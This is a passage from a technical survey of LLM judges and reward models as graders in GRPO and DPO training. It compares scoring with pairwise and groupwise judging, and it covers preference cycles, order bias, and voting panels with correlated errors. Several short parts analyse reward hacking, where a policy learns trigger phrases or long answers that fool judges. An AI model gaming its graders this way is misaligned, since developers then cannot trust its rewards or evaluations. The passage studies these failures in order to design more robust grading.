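| Safety | 90.5% | 71.4% |
| Reasoning | 97.3% | 88.5% |

The study then used the graders to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Only the checklist improved the model on all five benchmarks. On FollowBench, a test of instructions with several constraints, the share of answers that met every constraint rose from 71.4% to 75.3% with the checklist and fell to 70.4% with ArmoRM. Training with Skywork, a reward model that ranked near the top of RewardBench, lowered this share to 69.5% but led to a much higher score than the checklist did on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness.

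The grader that ranked answers worse on RewardBench could still train the more consistent model because RewardBench covers different answers and different qualities from those that mattered in training. A grader can rank answers badly on safety and still rank them well by how closely they follow instructions. The study also trained only on the 40% of answer pairs with the largest score differences, so the checklist's mistakes on close pairs did little harm.

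The training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses only the order of the two scores in each pair to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. The results therefore support measuring ranking on the target task, but provide little evidence about how the distance between scores affects GRPO.

The same 72B judge did worse without a checklist, leaving the model below its starting point on four of the five benchmarks. In one example, the judge gave 100 out of 100 both to a correct Spanish translation and to a jumble of several languages. The checklist judge gave the translation 95.2 and the jumble 0.

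### Errors among the best answers

Ranking accuracy counts every pair equally, but some ranking mistakes do much more harm than others. Suppose eight answers have true qualities from 1 to 8, and two graders each give them the scores 1 to 8 but reverse seven of the 28 pairs. Both graders have a ranking accuracy of 75%.

One grader gives the worst of eight answers the top score, and so an advantage of +1.53, but keeps the other seven in the right order. Another grader ranks the three best answers correctly and makes all its mistakes among the other five. If each answer's probability changes in proportion to its advantage, training with the first grader improves quality by a third as much as training with a perfect ranking would, and training with the second improves it by more than 60% as much.

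An exploitable error resembles the first grader's mistake, because any answer that triggers it can jump to the top of its group, however bad the answer is. If few answers trigger the error, it affects few pairs and hardly lowers the grader's average ranking accuracy. Mistakes in ranking good answers against each other also matter more as training goes on, because the policy produces fewer bad answers that are easy to rank. A grader's ranking accuracy on the untrained policy's answers can therefore overstate how well it will rank answers later in training.

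### Scores that differ for no good reason

A grader that adds a random decimal to every score never produces a tie, but the extra differences carry no information. A measure of ranking accuracy that counts each tie as half correct won't reveal this problem, because breaking every tie with a coin toss leaves the accuracy unchanged on average. The coin tosses still add random variation to the updates.

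The harm is greatest in groups where all the answers are equally good, because dividing by σ turns chance differences into full-sized advantages. This could explain why finer ratings helped with Zhang and colleagues' stronger judge but not with the weaker one, whose extra distinctions may have been mostly noise.

A developer therefore needs to know both how often a grader's scores tie and how often the order is right when they don't. RM-Gemma-2B showed that reward variance, like the tie rate, doesn't measure whether the order is right, because wrong distinctions raise variance as much as correct ones.

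### Methods that depend on absolute scores

The harsh grader is harmless only if a constant shift in the scores doesn't affect the training method. The table shows how lowering every score by the same amount, or moving all the scores closer together, affects several uses of a score.

| Use of the score | Same amount off every answer | Scores moved closer together |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | no effect | no effect |
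| Dr. GRPO or RLOO | no effect | smaller updates |
| Choosing the best of several answers | no effect | no effect |
| Keeping answers above a pass mark | fewer kept | can change which are kept |
| Adding the score to another reward under GRPO | no effect | other reward counts for more |
| Multiplying the score by another reward under GRPO | can change the order | no effect |

Choosing the best of several answers depends only on how they are ranked. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model with perfect ranking accuracy is always optimal for this, even if its scores are very close together. Reinforcement learning with the same reward model could still be slow.

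GRPO rescales only the total reward, so adding another reward to a judge's score can outweigh the judge's ranking. Suppose a judge scores a group of answers between 0.50 and 0.55, and each answer can also earn a bonus of 0.2 for correct formatting. The worst answer with the right format then gets a higher reward than the best answer without it. Even if the judge ranked all the answers correctly, the policy learns mainly about formatting until nearly every answer earns the bonus.

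## Judges that compare answers and judges that score them one at a time

GRPO learns from how the answers in a group compare, so a developer can ask the judge to compare them directly instead of scoring each one alone. Comparing every pair takes many more judge calls. The verdicts can also contradict each other, and the judge can favor whichever answer comes first, problems that separate scores don't have.

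### Four ways to grade a group of eight

- Pointwise scoring: the judge reads the prompt and one answer, then gives a score. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, used a scale on which 1.0 means a sound derivation, 0.5 a partly valid one, and 0.0 missing or nonsensical reasoning.
- Pairwise comparison: the judge reads two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie, and repeats this for all 28 pairs. An answer's reward is its win rate, which is its wins plus half its ties, divided by seven.
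- Reference-anchored comparison: the judge compares each answer with the same fixed reference answer. A win earns 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0.
- Groupwise ranking: the judge reads all eight answers in one call and sorts them into tiers. Each answer gets one point for every answer in a lower tier and half a point for every other answer in its own tier, divided by seven. The result is again a win rate, but without separate comparisons.

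A judge that reads two or more answers may favour one because of its position. Comparing each pair in both orders reveals this bias but doubles the number of calls.

| Method | Judge calls | Calls with both orders | Texts read, one order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 8 | not needed | 8 |
| Pairwise | 28 | 56 | 56 |
| Reference-anchored | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Groupwise | 1 | 2 | 8 |

The cost of comparing every pair grows quickly. A group of 16 needs 120 pairwise calls in one order, compared with 16 pointwise calls.

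Comparing each answer with a fixed reference takes little compute, but it allows only three different rewards and stops being useful once the policy is much better or much worse than the reference. If a policy beats the reference 90% of the time on every prompt, all eight answers win in about 43% of groups, and those groups add nothing to the update.

Groupwise ranking needs a judge that can keep track of eight long answers at once. Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, trained a ranking model that takes four answers at a time, so they split each group of eight in two. The best answer in a weak half gets the same rank as the best in a strong half. Even if the model ranked every set of four perfectly, its ranks alone would correctly order only about 87% of the pairs in the group of eight, counting ties as half correct.

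### Turning verdicts into rewards

Suppose four answers have the true order A, B, C, D, and a pairwise judge gets at most one of the six comparisons wrong. The table lists the win rates and GRPO advantages in the order A, B, C, D.

| Judge's mistake | Win rates | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| B beats A | 0.67, 1, 0.33, 0 | +0.45, +1.34, −0.45, −1.34 |
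| C beats A | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67, 0 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| D beats A | 0.67, 0.67, 0.33, 0.33 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |

In the third row, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which is a preference cycle. No ranking can agree with all three verdicts. The three answers have equal win rates, so the update encourages C as much as A, although it should have discouraged C. It also discourages D more strongly than before. If the group had contained only A, B and C, every win rate would have been one half and every advantage zero.

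The mistake in the second row creates no cycle, because the verdicts fit the order B, A, C, D. Verdicts can therefore be consistent and still wrong. Pointwise scores can never form a cycle, since numbers always have an order, but that order can also be wrong.

### How often judges contradict themselves

*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted cycles on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with four answers to each prompt. The share of these groups of four answers that contained a cycle ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.2 to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

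These figures reflect only a small part of the judges' mistakes. With its main prompt, Qwen3-32B had cycles in 6.7% of groups and picked the better answer in 85.7% of comparisons. If the other 14% of its choices had been independent random errors, about a third of the groups would have contained a cycle. An independent error rate of only 2% to 3% would explain the observed figure. Ties account for some of the difference, because a tie can't be part of a cycle, but many of the mistakes probably fit a single wrong ranking, such as longest answer first, which produces no cycles.

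A low cycle rate can also mean that the judge avoids choosing. With a more cautious prompt, Qwen3-32B had cycles in 2.3% of groups, but its accuracy fell to 76.8%.

Cycles become much more common in larger groups. If each comparison independently has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, about 7% of groups of four answers and 41% of groups of eight contain a cycle.

To fix this, Liu and colleagues propose sorting the answers mainly by wins minus losses, discarding every verdict that contradicts this order, and calculating the rewards from the rest. In the cycle above, A, B and C have the same record, so the method has to break the tie arbitrarily and may discard a correct verdict. Larger groups provide more evidence about which verdict is wrong. In simulations with independent errors, 76% of the discarded verdicts were wrong in groups of eight, and 92% in groups of twelve.

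The repair had a small effect on trained models. It raised the average score on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests, from 51.6 to 52.9 for one model and from 51.9 to 52.5 for another, while repeated runs differed by about one point. Some cycles may be legitimate, because a judge can have good reasons for all three verdicts if A is the most accurate answer, B the best written and C the most complete.

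### Which format finds the better answer more often

The cleanest test of scoring against comparing comes from outside language-model training. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, fixed the test and its decision rule in advance. Two Gemini models judged 2,046 written descriptions of simulated moon landings. They scored each description from 0 to 10, compared selected pairs in both orders, and ranked whole groups. The simulator's reward determined which landing in each pair was better. The table gives each format's ranking accuracy, with ties counted as half correct.

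| Judge | Scores | Ranking | Direct comparison | Pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

The judges did 7 to 10 points better when they compared descriptions than when they scored them one at a time, and the gap was wider for Flash, the stronger judge. Flash was slightly better than Flash-Lite at comparing but slightly worse at scoring, because it gave nearly half of the descriptions either a 0 or a 9.

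Much of the gap comes from these ties. When Flash-Lite gave two answers different scores, it was right about 63% of the time, close to the 64% for its rankings. A scale with more levels might therefore have helped, although the pairs with different scores were probably easier to judge. Ties explain less of the gap for Flash, which was right only 61% of the time when its scores differed.

When two landings were almost equally good, the judges were close to chance in every format. Measuring the judges against the simulator's reward also understates their accuracy, because the simulator gives no landing bonus to a lander that stands still with its engines firing slightly, and the judges' instructions did not mention this rule.

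*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured whether judges repeat their own verdicts. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared 29 pairs of good answers 50 times and scored every answer 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the pairwise verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same pair. This share was above 20% for 28% of the pairs and reached 56% for one.

The judges often picked a winner even when their own scores barely differed. The average gap between the two answers' mean scores was 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan concludes that forcing a judge to choose exaggerates weak or non-existent differences.

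The same data fit the opposite explanation, that comparing reveals differences too small for the scores to show. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6. The gaps between paired answers were so small that, by a rough calculation, scoring each answer once would give the same order as the 50-score averages only about 60% to 65% of the time. A single pairwise verdict matched the judge's usual verdict about 86% of the time. The study has no independent record of which answers were better, so it cannot show whether the more repeatable verdicts were also more accurate. It also used closely matched answers, and its judges all came from one company.

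Jia and colleagues ran a similar test on groupwise ranking. They graded eight answers to each of 500 prompts, repeating the grading four times. The variance of an answer's reward across repeats was 0.026 with pointwise scores and 0.016 with groupwise ranking. But they ranked only the answers that a rule-based checker had accepted, and the rest always got a ranking reward of zero. If the average includes those answers, part of the reduction comes from their constant zeros.

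### Order bias

In Yagubyan's test, GPT-4o-mini favoured the answer labelled first on 21 of the 29 pairs, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o-mini had written one answer in every pair, and Yagubyan notes that it may have preferred its own writing, so its result may not be pure order bias.

Order bias can badly distort a single group. If eight answers are equally good and the judge always picks the one it reads first in each pair, the first answer in the list gets an advantage of +1.53 and the last gets −1.53. If the judge sees each pair in both orders, each answer in the pair wins once, so every win rate is one half and every advantage is zero.

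Order bias averages out over many groups if the order of the answers is unrelated to their content. Yu proves that the bias then adds random variation to the update without changing its expected direction. In simulated landings with artificial errors in about 25% of comparisons, the average final return fell from 262 to 70 when the errors were independent, but only to 250 when they came from order bias.

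The order in which a judge sees the answers can accidentally correlate with their content. If the training software lists answers in the order the policy finishes them, short answers tend to come first, and a judge that favours the first answer will train the policy to write short answers. Shuffling the answers before each call prevents this and requires no extra judge calls.

When every answer is compared with the same reference in the same position, the judge's position bias favors none of them over the others, but it may turn all the close comparisons into losses or all of them into wins.

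### Effects on the trained policy

Few studies have trained language models on both kinds of judging. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison the most, running each method five times. They trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO and Qwen3-8B with a related method, using 1,000 user requests and Qwen3-32B as the judge. Other models then graded the results. The MT-Bench rows average the scores for that test's first and second questions.

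| Test | Model | No training | Pointwise | Groupwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 14B | 49.1 | 48.4 | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 8B | 49.2 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 51.9 |
| WritingBench | 14B | 7.95 | 8.12 | 8.24 | 8.44 |
| WritingBench | 8B | 7.65 | 7.86 | 8.11 | 8.39 |
| MT-Bench | 14B | 7.03 | 7.66 | 7.39 | 7.34 |
| MT-Bench | 8B | 6.11 | 6.88 | 7.00 | 6.78 |

Pairwise judging gave the best result on Arena-Hard and WritingBench for both models, but the worst of the three on MT-Bench. It uses 3.5 times as many judge calls as pointwise scoring for a group of eight answers, so some of its advantage may come from the extra judging. The runs were probably too short to show whether a policy would learn to exploit one format sooner than another.

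Jia and colleagues found that groupwise ranking worked better than pointwise scoring and needed fewer calls to the judge. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads images as well as text, on problems with known answers. A checker gave 1 for a correct answer, and GPT-OSS-20B graded the reasoning. Their main measure counts an answer as right only if the reasoning supports it. On this measure, the model averaged 47.4% across five tests with the checker alone, 52.3% with pointwise scores added and 54.7% with groupwise ranking added. Other ways of converting ranks into rewards all gave more than 53%.

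The two judges in that comparison differed in more than format. The pointwise judge scored every answer, so a wrong answer with plausible reasoning could earn almost as much as a correct one with poor reasoning. The groupwise judge only redistributed rewards among correct answers. A pointwise judge that graded only the correct answers would have made the comparison fairer. One test, WeMath, also accounts for more than half of the 2.4-point difference.

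Niu and colleagues show how much the choice of grader can matter independently of the format. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to write, first with the scores of two existing reward models and then with the same scores converted to ranks, which keeps the order of the answers and changes only the distances between them.

| Reward for writing | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 70.06 |
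| Skywork, scores | 72.88 |
| Skywork, ranks | 73.64 |
| URM, scores | 73.12 |
| URM, ranks | 74.71 |
| New ranking model | 81.33 |

Converting scores to ranks added 0.8 and 1.6 points, while switching to the new ranking model added much more. But the new model was also trained on different data, and a scoring model trained on those data might have done just as well. In mathematics, where both methods also used the answer key, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 32.1% with the ranking model, 31.9% with ranks from an ordinary scoring model, and 31.3% when trained on the answer key alone. These results give little evidence that judging the answers together helped.

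### What separate scores can do that comparisons cannot

When answers in a group are compared with each other, their average win rate is always one half, regardless of their quality. The training reward therefore stays flat even if the policy improves or collapses, so the developer needs another way to track quality. Pointwise scores can do this, although they can be misleading if the judge is exploitable. A win rate against a fixed reference also works until the policy wins or loses nearly every time.

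Absolute scores are also useful when every answer in a group is bad. If a pointwise judge gives all eight answers 0.1, GRPO makes no update, but the software can flag the prompt as too hard. A training method that doesn't subtract the group average, such as PPO with a critic, can make all eight less likely. A pairwise judge that has to pick winners produces full-sized advantages from the same group, and if it can't tell the bad answers apart, those advantages are just noise.

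Yu ran into this problem when training a simulated lander on an AI judge's rankings. The lander had to finish on the left half of the pad, and before training the judge had picked the left landing in 98% of left–right pairs. But in all five runs, the lander crashed in every episode. Early in training the judge had to compare one crash with another, and the descriptions left out the speeds it needed. After Yu added the speeds, nearly every flight that didn't crash ended on the left. However, only 27% of flights landed, compared with 92% when the simulator supplied the comparisons. Yu did not train a lander on the judge's separate scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have worked better.

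Comparisons also don't measure how bad a loss is. In one of Yu's examples, a safe action always earns 0, while a risky one earns 1 nine times out of ten and loses 20 otherwise. The risky action is worse on average (−1.1) but wins 90% of comparisons, so training on comparisons favours it. Switching to numerical scores is not enough to fix this, because dividing by σ has a similar effect. In a related test with five actions, GRPO led to the risky action in all 20 runs, while an update without the division avoided it in all 20. A developer training a model that is usually helpful but occasionally gives dangerous advice would need absolute scores and an update that preserves their size.

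Jia and colleagues combined the two approaches by using a checker to decide which answers are correct and a judge to rank only those. When all eight answers are correct, the checker alone would leave the policy unchanged, but any ranking without ties gives half of them a negative advantage. Niu and colleagues limited this harm by never letting a correct answer's advantage fall below −0.001.

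## Repeated grading, voting and panels of graders

If a judge wrongly rejects an answer, it may accept the same answer on a second reading, or a different judge may accept it straight away. Developers therefore often collect several verdicts on each answer and combine them. They can do this in three ways, which remove different errors:

- Sampling one judge several times removes errors that come from randomness in the judge's output. It can't remove a mistake that the judge makes on nearly every reading.
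- Rewording the judge's prompt can also remove errors that depend on wording or layout, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first.
- Combining different judges can also remove one model's own biases, as long as the other judges don't share them.

In all three the graders vote, unlike the methods described earlier that use the policy's own majority answer as the key.

### From independent votes to effective votes

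Suppose a judge is wrong 20% of the time and its errors are independent. A majority of five verdicts is wrong if at least three of them are wrong, which has probability

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

Five votes therefore cut the error rate from 20% to 5.8%. Three votes would cut it to 10.4% and nine to 2.0%. If the 20% error rate is the same for right and wrong answers, five votes raise J from 0.6 to 0.88. By the 1/J² estimate, training needs about 1.3 times as many rollouts as with a perfect grader, compared with 2.8 times for a single verdict.

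Repeated verdicts from one judge seldom do this well, because some answers are harder to judge than others. If the judge always misjudges 10% of answers and misjudges the rest 11% of the time, its overall error rate is still 20%, but five votes reduce it only to 11%, and no number of votes can bring it below 10%. Voting also increases the error rate on answers that the judge usually gets wrong, with five votes turning a 60% chance of error into 68%.

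Correlation measures how far the errors overlap. If n grades have errors with the same variance v, and each pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of their average is v(1 + (n − 1)r) / n. The average of m independent grades has variance v / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Xin used the same formula for errors within a group of rollouts. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so adding judges soon stops helping.

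| Correlation r | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The formula describes averages, not majority votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that the formula compares the variances of raw errors correctly only if all judges' errors have equal variance. Two panels with the same effective number of votes can therefore differ in accuracy.

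### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation for nine models from seven developers on four tests of 1,000 items each. Three tests were about inference, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and their correct labels were the majority choice of 100 people. The fourth was RewardBench. The last column gives the panel's estimated accuracy if the judges had made errors at the same rates but independently, allowing for item difficulty.

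| Test | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by a negligible 0.2 points. However, a developer needs correct labels to identify the best judge. The average judge scored 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel was a better choice than a judge picked at random.

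Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But this can't explain most of the overlap, because the nine judges still had only 2.7 effective votes on the MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Agreement among the judges was also weaker evidence than it would have been if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same verdict on MNLI, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent errors would have made that about 0.02%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* proves that a voting rule that assumes independence can keep getting a constant share of verdicts wrong however many judges are added, even if each judge is better than chance.

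Choosing judges from different companies did not help much. The average correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones, and the highest, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels e-commerce data, found a larger difference, with 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt provided about 2.6 effective votes, and adding a new prompt helped less than adding a new model family. Unlike Kohli's panel, this one beat every individual judge. Equal votes are more likely to help when the judges are about equally accurate, since weaker judges can outvote a much better one.

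Kohli also reran all nine judges with a reworded prompt, and again at a higher temperature, which makes the output more random. Neither changed the correlation, so it doesn't come from one particular prompt, but these runs didn't test a panel that mixes prompts. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy.

More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting, except for one unstable method that helped on RewardBench but hurt on AlphaNLI. Weighting may work better for the criteria in a rubric, which can also overlap. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gave less weight to correlated criteria. GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, was 73.3% with these weights and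 70.0% with equal ones, a difference of about 12 of the 350 pairs.

### Repeated grades on a benchmark

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) measured how much repeated grading improves a judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2. The judge scored each of four answers from 1 to 10, and a prompt counted as correct only if the best answer scored higher than the other three. GPT-5.4 was right on 71.7% of prompts with one grade per answer and on 81.5% with the average of eight, which cost five times as much. About 70% of the gain came from the first three grades.

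Most of this gain probably comes from breaking ties, which counted as mistakes and fell from 20.4% of prompts to 4.5%. If these were all ties for first place, the share of prompts on which the judge gave a wrong answer the highest score rose from 7.9% to 14.0%. If ties had been broken by coin toss, the single grades would have been up to about 82% accurate and the averages about 84%. In GRPO, a tie provides no information rather than counting as an error, so the benefit to training may be much smaller than ten points.

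Other improvements cost less. Adding a sentence to the prompt about what matters in each category raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 3 points at almost no cost. With that sentence and eight grades per answer, the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 85.8%, at 1.3 times the cost of grading once with GPT-5.4. Using eight grades also raised accuracy at temperature zero, from 72.5% to 77.1%. Outputs still vary at that setting, though developers often expect them to be identical.

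### Training with up to 32 grades per answer

In *ODRPO*, Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) tested repeated grading during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general instructions, and a 30B Qwen judge rated each answer from 1 to 10.

The judge was very inconsistent. When it rated the same eight answers 16 times, the median Kendall's W was 0.61, where 1 means that every ranking is the same and a value close to 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. For some answers the ratings had a standard deviation of about 4.5, which on this scale means that the judge gave the same answer the lowest mark nearly half the time and the highest mark the rest of the time. This may be partly because the prompt required the lowest mark for any answer that broke one of a list of requirements.

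Patel and colleagues then trained with 1, 8, 16 or 32 ratings per answer, using the most common rating as the reward. They used MaxRL, a method similar to GRPO that divides by the group's average reward instead of its standard deviation. With one rating per answer, the trained model won 53.2% of comparisons with the untrained one. The best result with more ratings was 54.6%, at 16 ratings, and the score was slightly lower at 32. With 805 test questions, a difference that small could be due to chance. Ordinary GRPO with a single rating scored 56.9%, so the choice of update rule mattered more than the extra ratings.

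Using the most common rating also discards information. Suppose the judge rates one answer 8 on 60% of readings and a better answer 8 on 90%, and rates both 7 the rest of the time. The most common rating is 8 for both, but the averages are 7.6 and 7.9.

Their alternative, ODRPO, needs only one rating per answer. It turns a rating from 1 to 10 into pass-or-fail results at a series of pass marks (at least 2, at least 3, and so on), calculates an advantage for each, and adds the advantages. Suppose four answers deserve an 8 and four deserve a 7, but the judge gives one of the better answers a 1. Under GRPO, the gap in advantage between the remaining 8s and the 7s shrinks from 2 to 0.46, because the error inflates σ. With separate pass marks, the error barely changes σ at the pass mark of 8, and the gap is 2.07.

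The misgraded answer still gets a large penalty. Its negative advantage is 5.6 times the gap between the 8s and the 7s under GRPO, and 8 times the gap with equally weighted pass marks. Patel and colleagues also tried giving more weight to pass marks that about half the group meets, and less to those below the group's median. With both weightings, the ratio in this example falls to 2.

The weighted versions raised the average score on three tests by 0.6 to 1.5 points in all eight comparisons, across two models and two kinds of update. They added no measurable time. In one setting, a training step took 30.4 seconds with ODRPO and 31.1 with GRPO. With MaxRL-style updates and one rating, ODRPO won 56.9% or 57.2% of comparisons, depending on the weighting. Both rates were higher than MaxRL's with any number of ratings. Extra ratings raised one version's win rate further, to 59.8% with 32 ratings.

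### Training with two judges

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on medical questions, using either one rubric judge or two. Their method, RaRE, combines two ideas:

- It weights judges by confidence. The software reads the probability that the judge assigns to each rating from 1 to 5, and uses the average rating under those probabilities. A judge whose probabilities are more spread out gets less weight.
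- It drops disputed rollouts. If the two ratings differ by more than 30% of the scale, the rollout gets the average reward of the undisputed ones, so its advantage is zero.

| Training judge | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged, disputes dropped | 0.347 |
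| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, averaged, disputes dropped | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, disputes dropped | 0.364 |

Plain averaging gave a result between those of the two judges. The full method beat the best single judge by 2.5 points, and it still ranked first when a model from another developer regraded the answers.

The gain may not be reliable, because small changes to the method produced large changes in the score. On a subset of 1,000 test prompts, averaging Gemini and DeepSeek scored 0.314 with no rollouts dropped, 0.273 with 2% dropped, 0.330 with 5% and 0.301 with 9%. It is hard to see why dropping 2% would lower the score and dropping 5% would raise it. Measuring confidence by the probability of the most likely rating lowered the score from 0.336 to 0.214, below the untrained model's score, though this change would usually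 alter the rewards only slightly. Differences between training runs could explain both results. The researchers also chose the 30% threshold using test prompts. On science questions, with each run repeated five times, the full method scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, which is not a significant difference.

Part of the improvement from confidence weighting may also come from finer rewards, because averaging over a judge's probabilities gives fractional ratings, which rarely tie.

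### Rules for combining verdicts

The next table gives the error rates of a panel of three judges with independent errors under different voting rules. The balanced judges each have an FPR and an FNR of 20%. The lenient judges each have an FPR of 40% and an FNR of 5%.

| Rule | Balanced: FPR, FNR | J | Lenient: FPR, FNR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20%, 20% | 0.60 | 40%, 5% | 0.55 |
| Majority accepts | 10.4%, 10.4% | 0.79 | 35.2%, 0.7% | 0.64 |
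| All three accept | 0.8%, 48.8% | 0.50 | 6.4%, 14.3% | 0.79 |
| At least one accepts | 48.8%, 0.8% | 0.50 | 78.4%, 0.01% | 0.22 |

Majority voting works best for balanced judges, and requiring unanimity works best for lenient ones. When judges give scores instead of votes, taking the lowest score has a similar effect to requiring unanimity. Leniency is common in practice. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from a group at the National University of Singapore, reports that most of the 14 models it tested accepted nearly all correct feedback on buggy programs but also accepted most of the incorrect feedback. The group proposes a minority veto, in which a few rejections are enough to reject an answer.

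The best rule can change if the judges share errors. Suppose all three lenient judges always accept the same 20% of wrong answers and their other errors are independent. Unanimity then has an FPR of 21% instead of 6%, and its J falls to 0.64, slightly below the 0.67 for majority voting.

Averaging the three verdicts leaves J unchanged but makes the reward vary less. With the balanced judges and large groups in which half the answers are right, averaging and majority voting both give a gap of 1.58 between the advantages of right and wrong answers, compared with 1.20 for one judge and 2 for a perfect grader.

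Majority voting and averaging differ more in groups where every answer is right. If a judge has an FNR of 10% and grades each of eight right answers once, about 57% of such groups contain different rewards and so produce an update from noise alone. Taking the majority of five independent verdicts per answer reduces this share to 7%, but averaging the five raises it to over 98%, because an answer accepted four times gets a different reward from one accepted five times. Dividing by σ enlarges these small differences.

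One corrupted judge can also bias an average without limit, as Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky show in *RoPoLL*, which proposes a more robust rule. On a scale from 1 to 10, though, one judge in five can move the average by at most 1.8 points, which is still often enough to reverse the order of two answers. The median of the five scores would usually move much less. However, Li (2026) finds in *Calibrate, Don’t Curate* that keeping the whole panel can work better than discarding the less accurate judges if the aim is to estimate a probability and some labelled examples are available for calibration.

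### More grades or more answers

Extra grades cost money that could pay for more rollouts. Suppose an answer costs a to generate and g to grade once, and each answer gets k grades. Let vₛ be the variance in reward that comes from which answers the policy happens to give, and vₑ the variance from random grading errors. For a fixed budget, the average signal is most precise when

k = √((vₑ / vₛ) × (a / g))

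For the balanced judge, with half the answers right, vₑ is 0.16 and vₛ is 0.09. If grading an answer takes as much compute as generating one, the formula gives 1.3 grades per answer, and the best whole number is one. If generating an answer takes ten times as much compute as grading it, four grades are best. The estimate assumes that grading errors are independent and that the update doesn't divide by σ.

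Patel and colleagues observe that calling the judge often costs more than generating the answer, in which case the budget should go to more answers. Repeated grading makes more sense when the policy spends a long time on each task and the judge reads only a short result. Neither of the training studies tests this trade-off, because both added grades without reducing the number of rollouts.

Lail and Markham tried regrading only the doubtful answers, sending those that a cheap judge scored inconsistently to an expensive judge. This gave 74.9% accuracy at 1.6 times the cost of the single GPT-5.4 grade. Eight grades from the cheap judge alone were more accurate, at 79.2%, and cost only 1.2 times as much as the single GPT-5.4 grade.

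### Errors that survive a vote

Combining judges' verdicts cannot reject a wrong answer that every judge accepts. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items. In Yue and Vance's experiments, a majority vote of five judges also failed to stop policies from refusing questions about former capitals.

Training can make such shared errors more common. Suppose a phrase makes one of three judges accept a wrong answer. Averaging the judges' scores gives that answer a third of the full reward, which may be enough to reinforce the phrase, while majority voting gives the answer nothing. But if the phrase makes two or all three judges accept a wrong answer, majority voting gives that answer the full reward, so the policy can still learn to use the phrase. The correlation between judges on the policy's answers before training may therefore understate how often they will all be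 wrong later.

Sampling one judge repeatedly can make an exploit more reliable. If a trigger fools the judge on 80% of readings, a majority vote over five readings accepts it 94% of the time. Egashira and colleagues' "python" trigger caused a full collapse only when it always worked, so voting could remove some of the protection that an inconsistent judge provides. Voting helps if the trigger works less than half the time. At 30%, for example, five votes reduce its success rate to 16%.

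Liu and colleagues point out that dropping disputed rollouts could discard cases in which only one judge notices a safety problem. The answer then gets an advantage of zero, so training doesn't discourage it.

The same study reports answer lengths for four training judges, and all four made the policy's answers longer, raising the average from 1,610 characters to between 3,016 and 4,742. If the judges share a preference for long answers, combining them won't remove it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a length penalty reduced the average from 3,869 to 1,815 characters, and the score rose from 0.296 to 0.314.

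## Correcting the update and adding a few trusted checks

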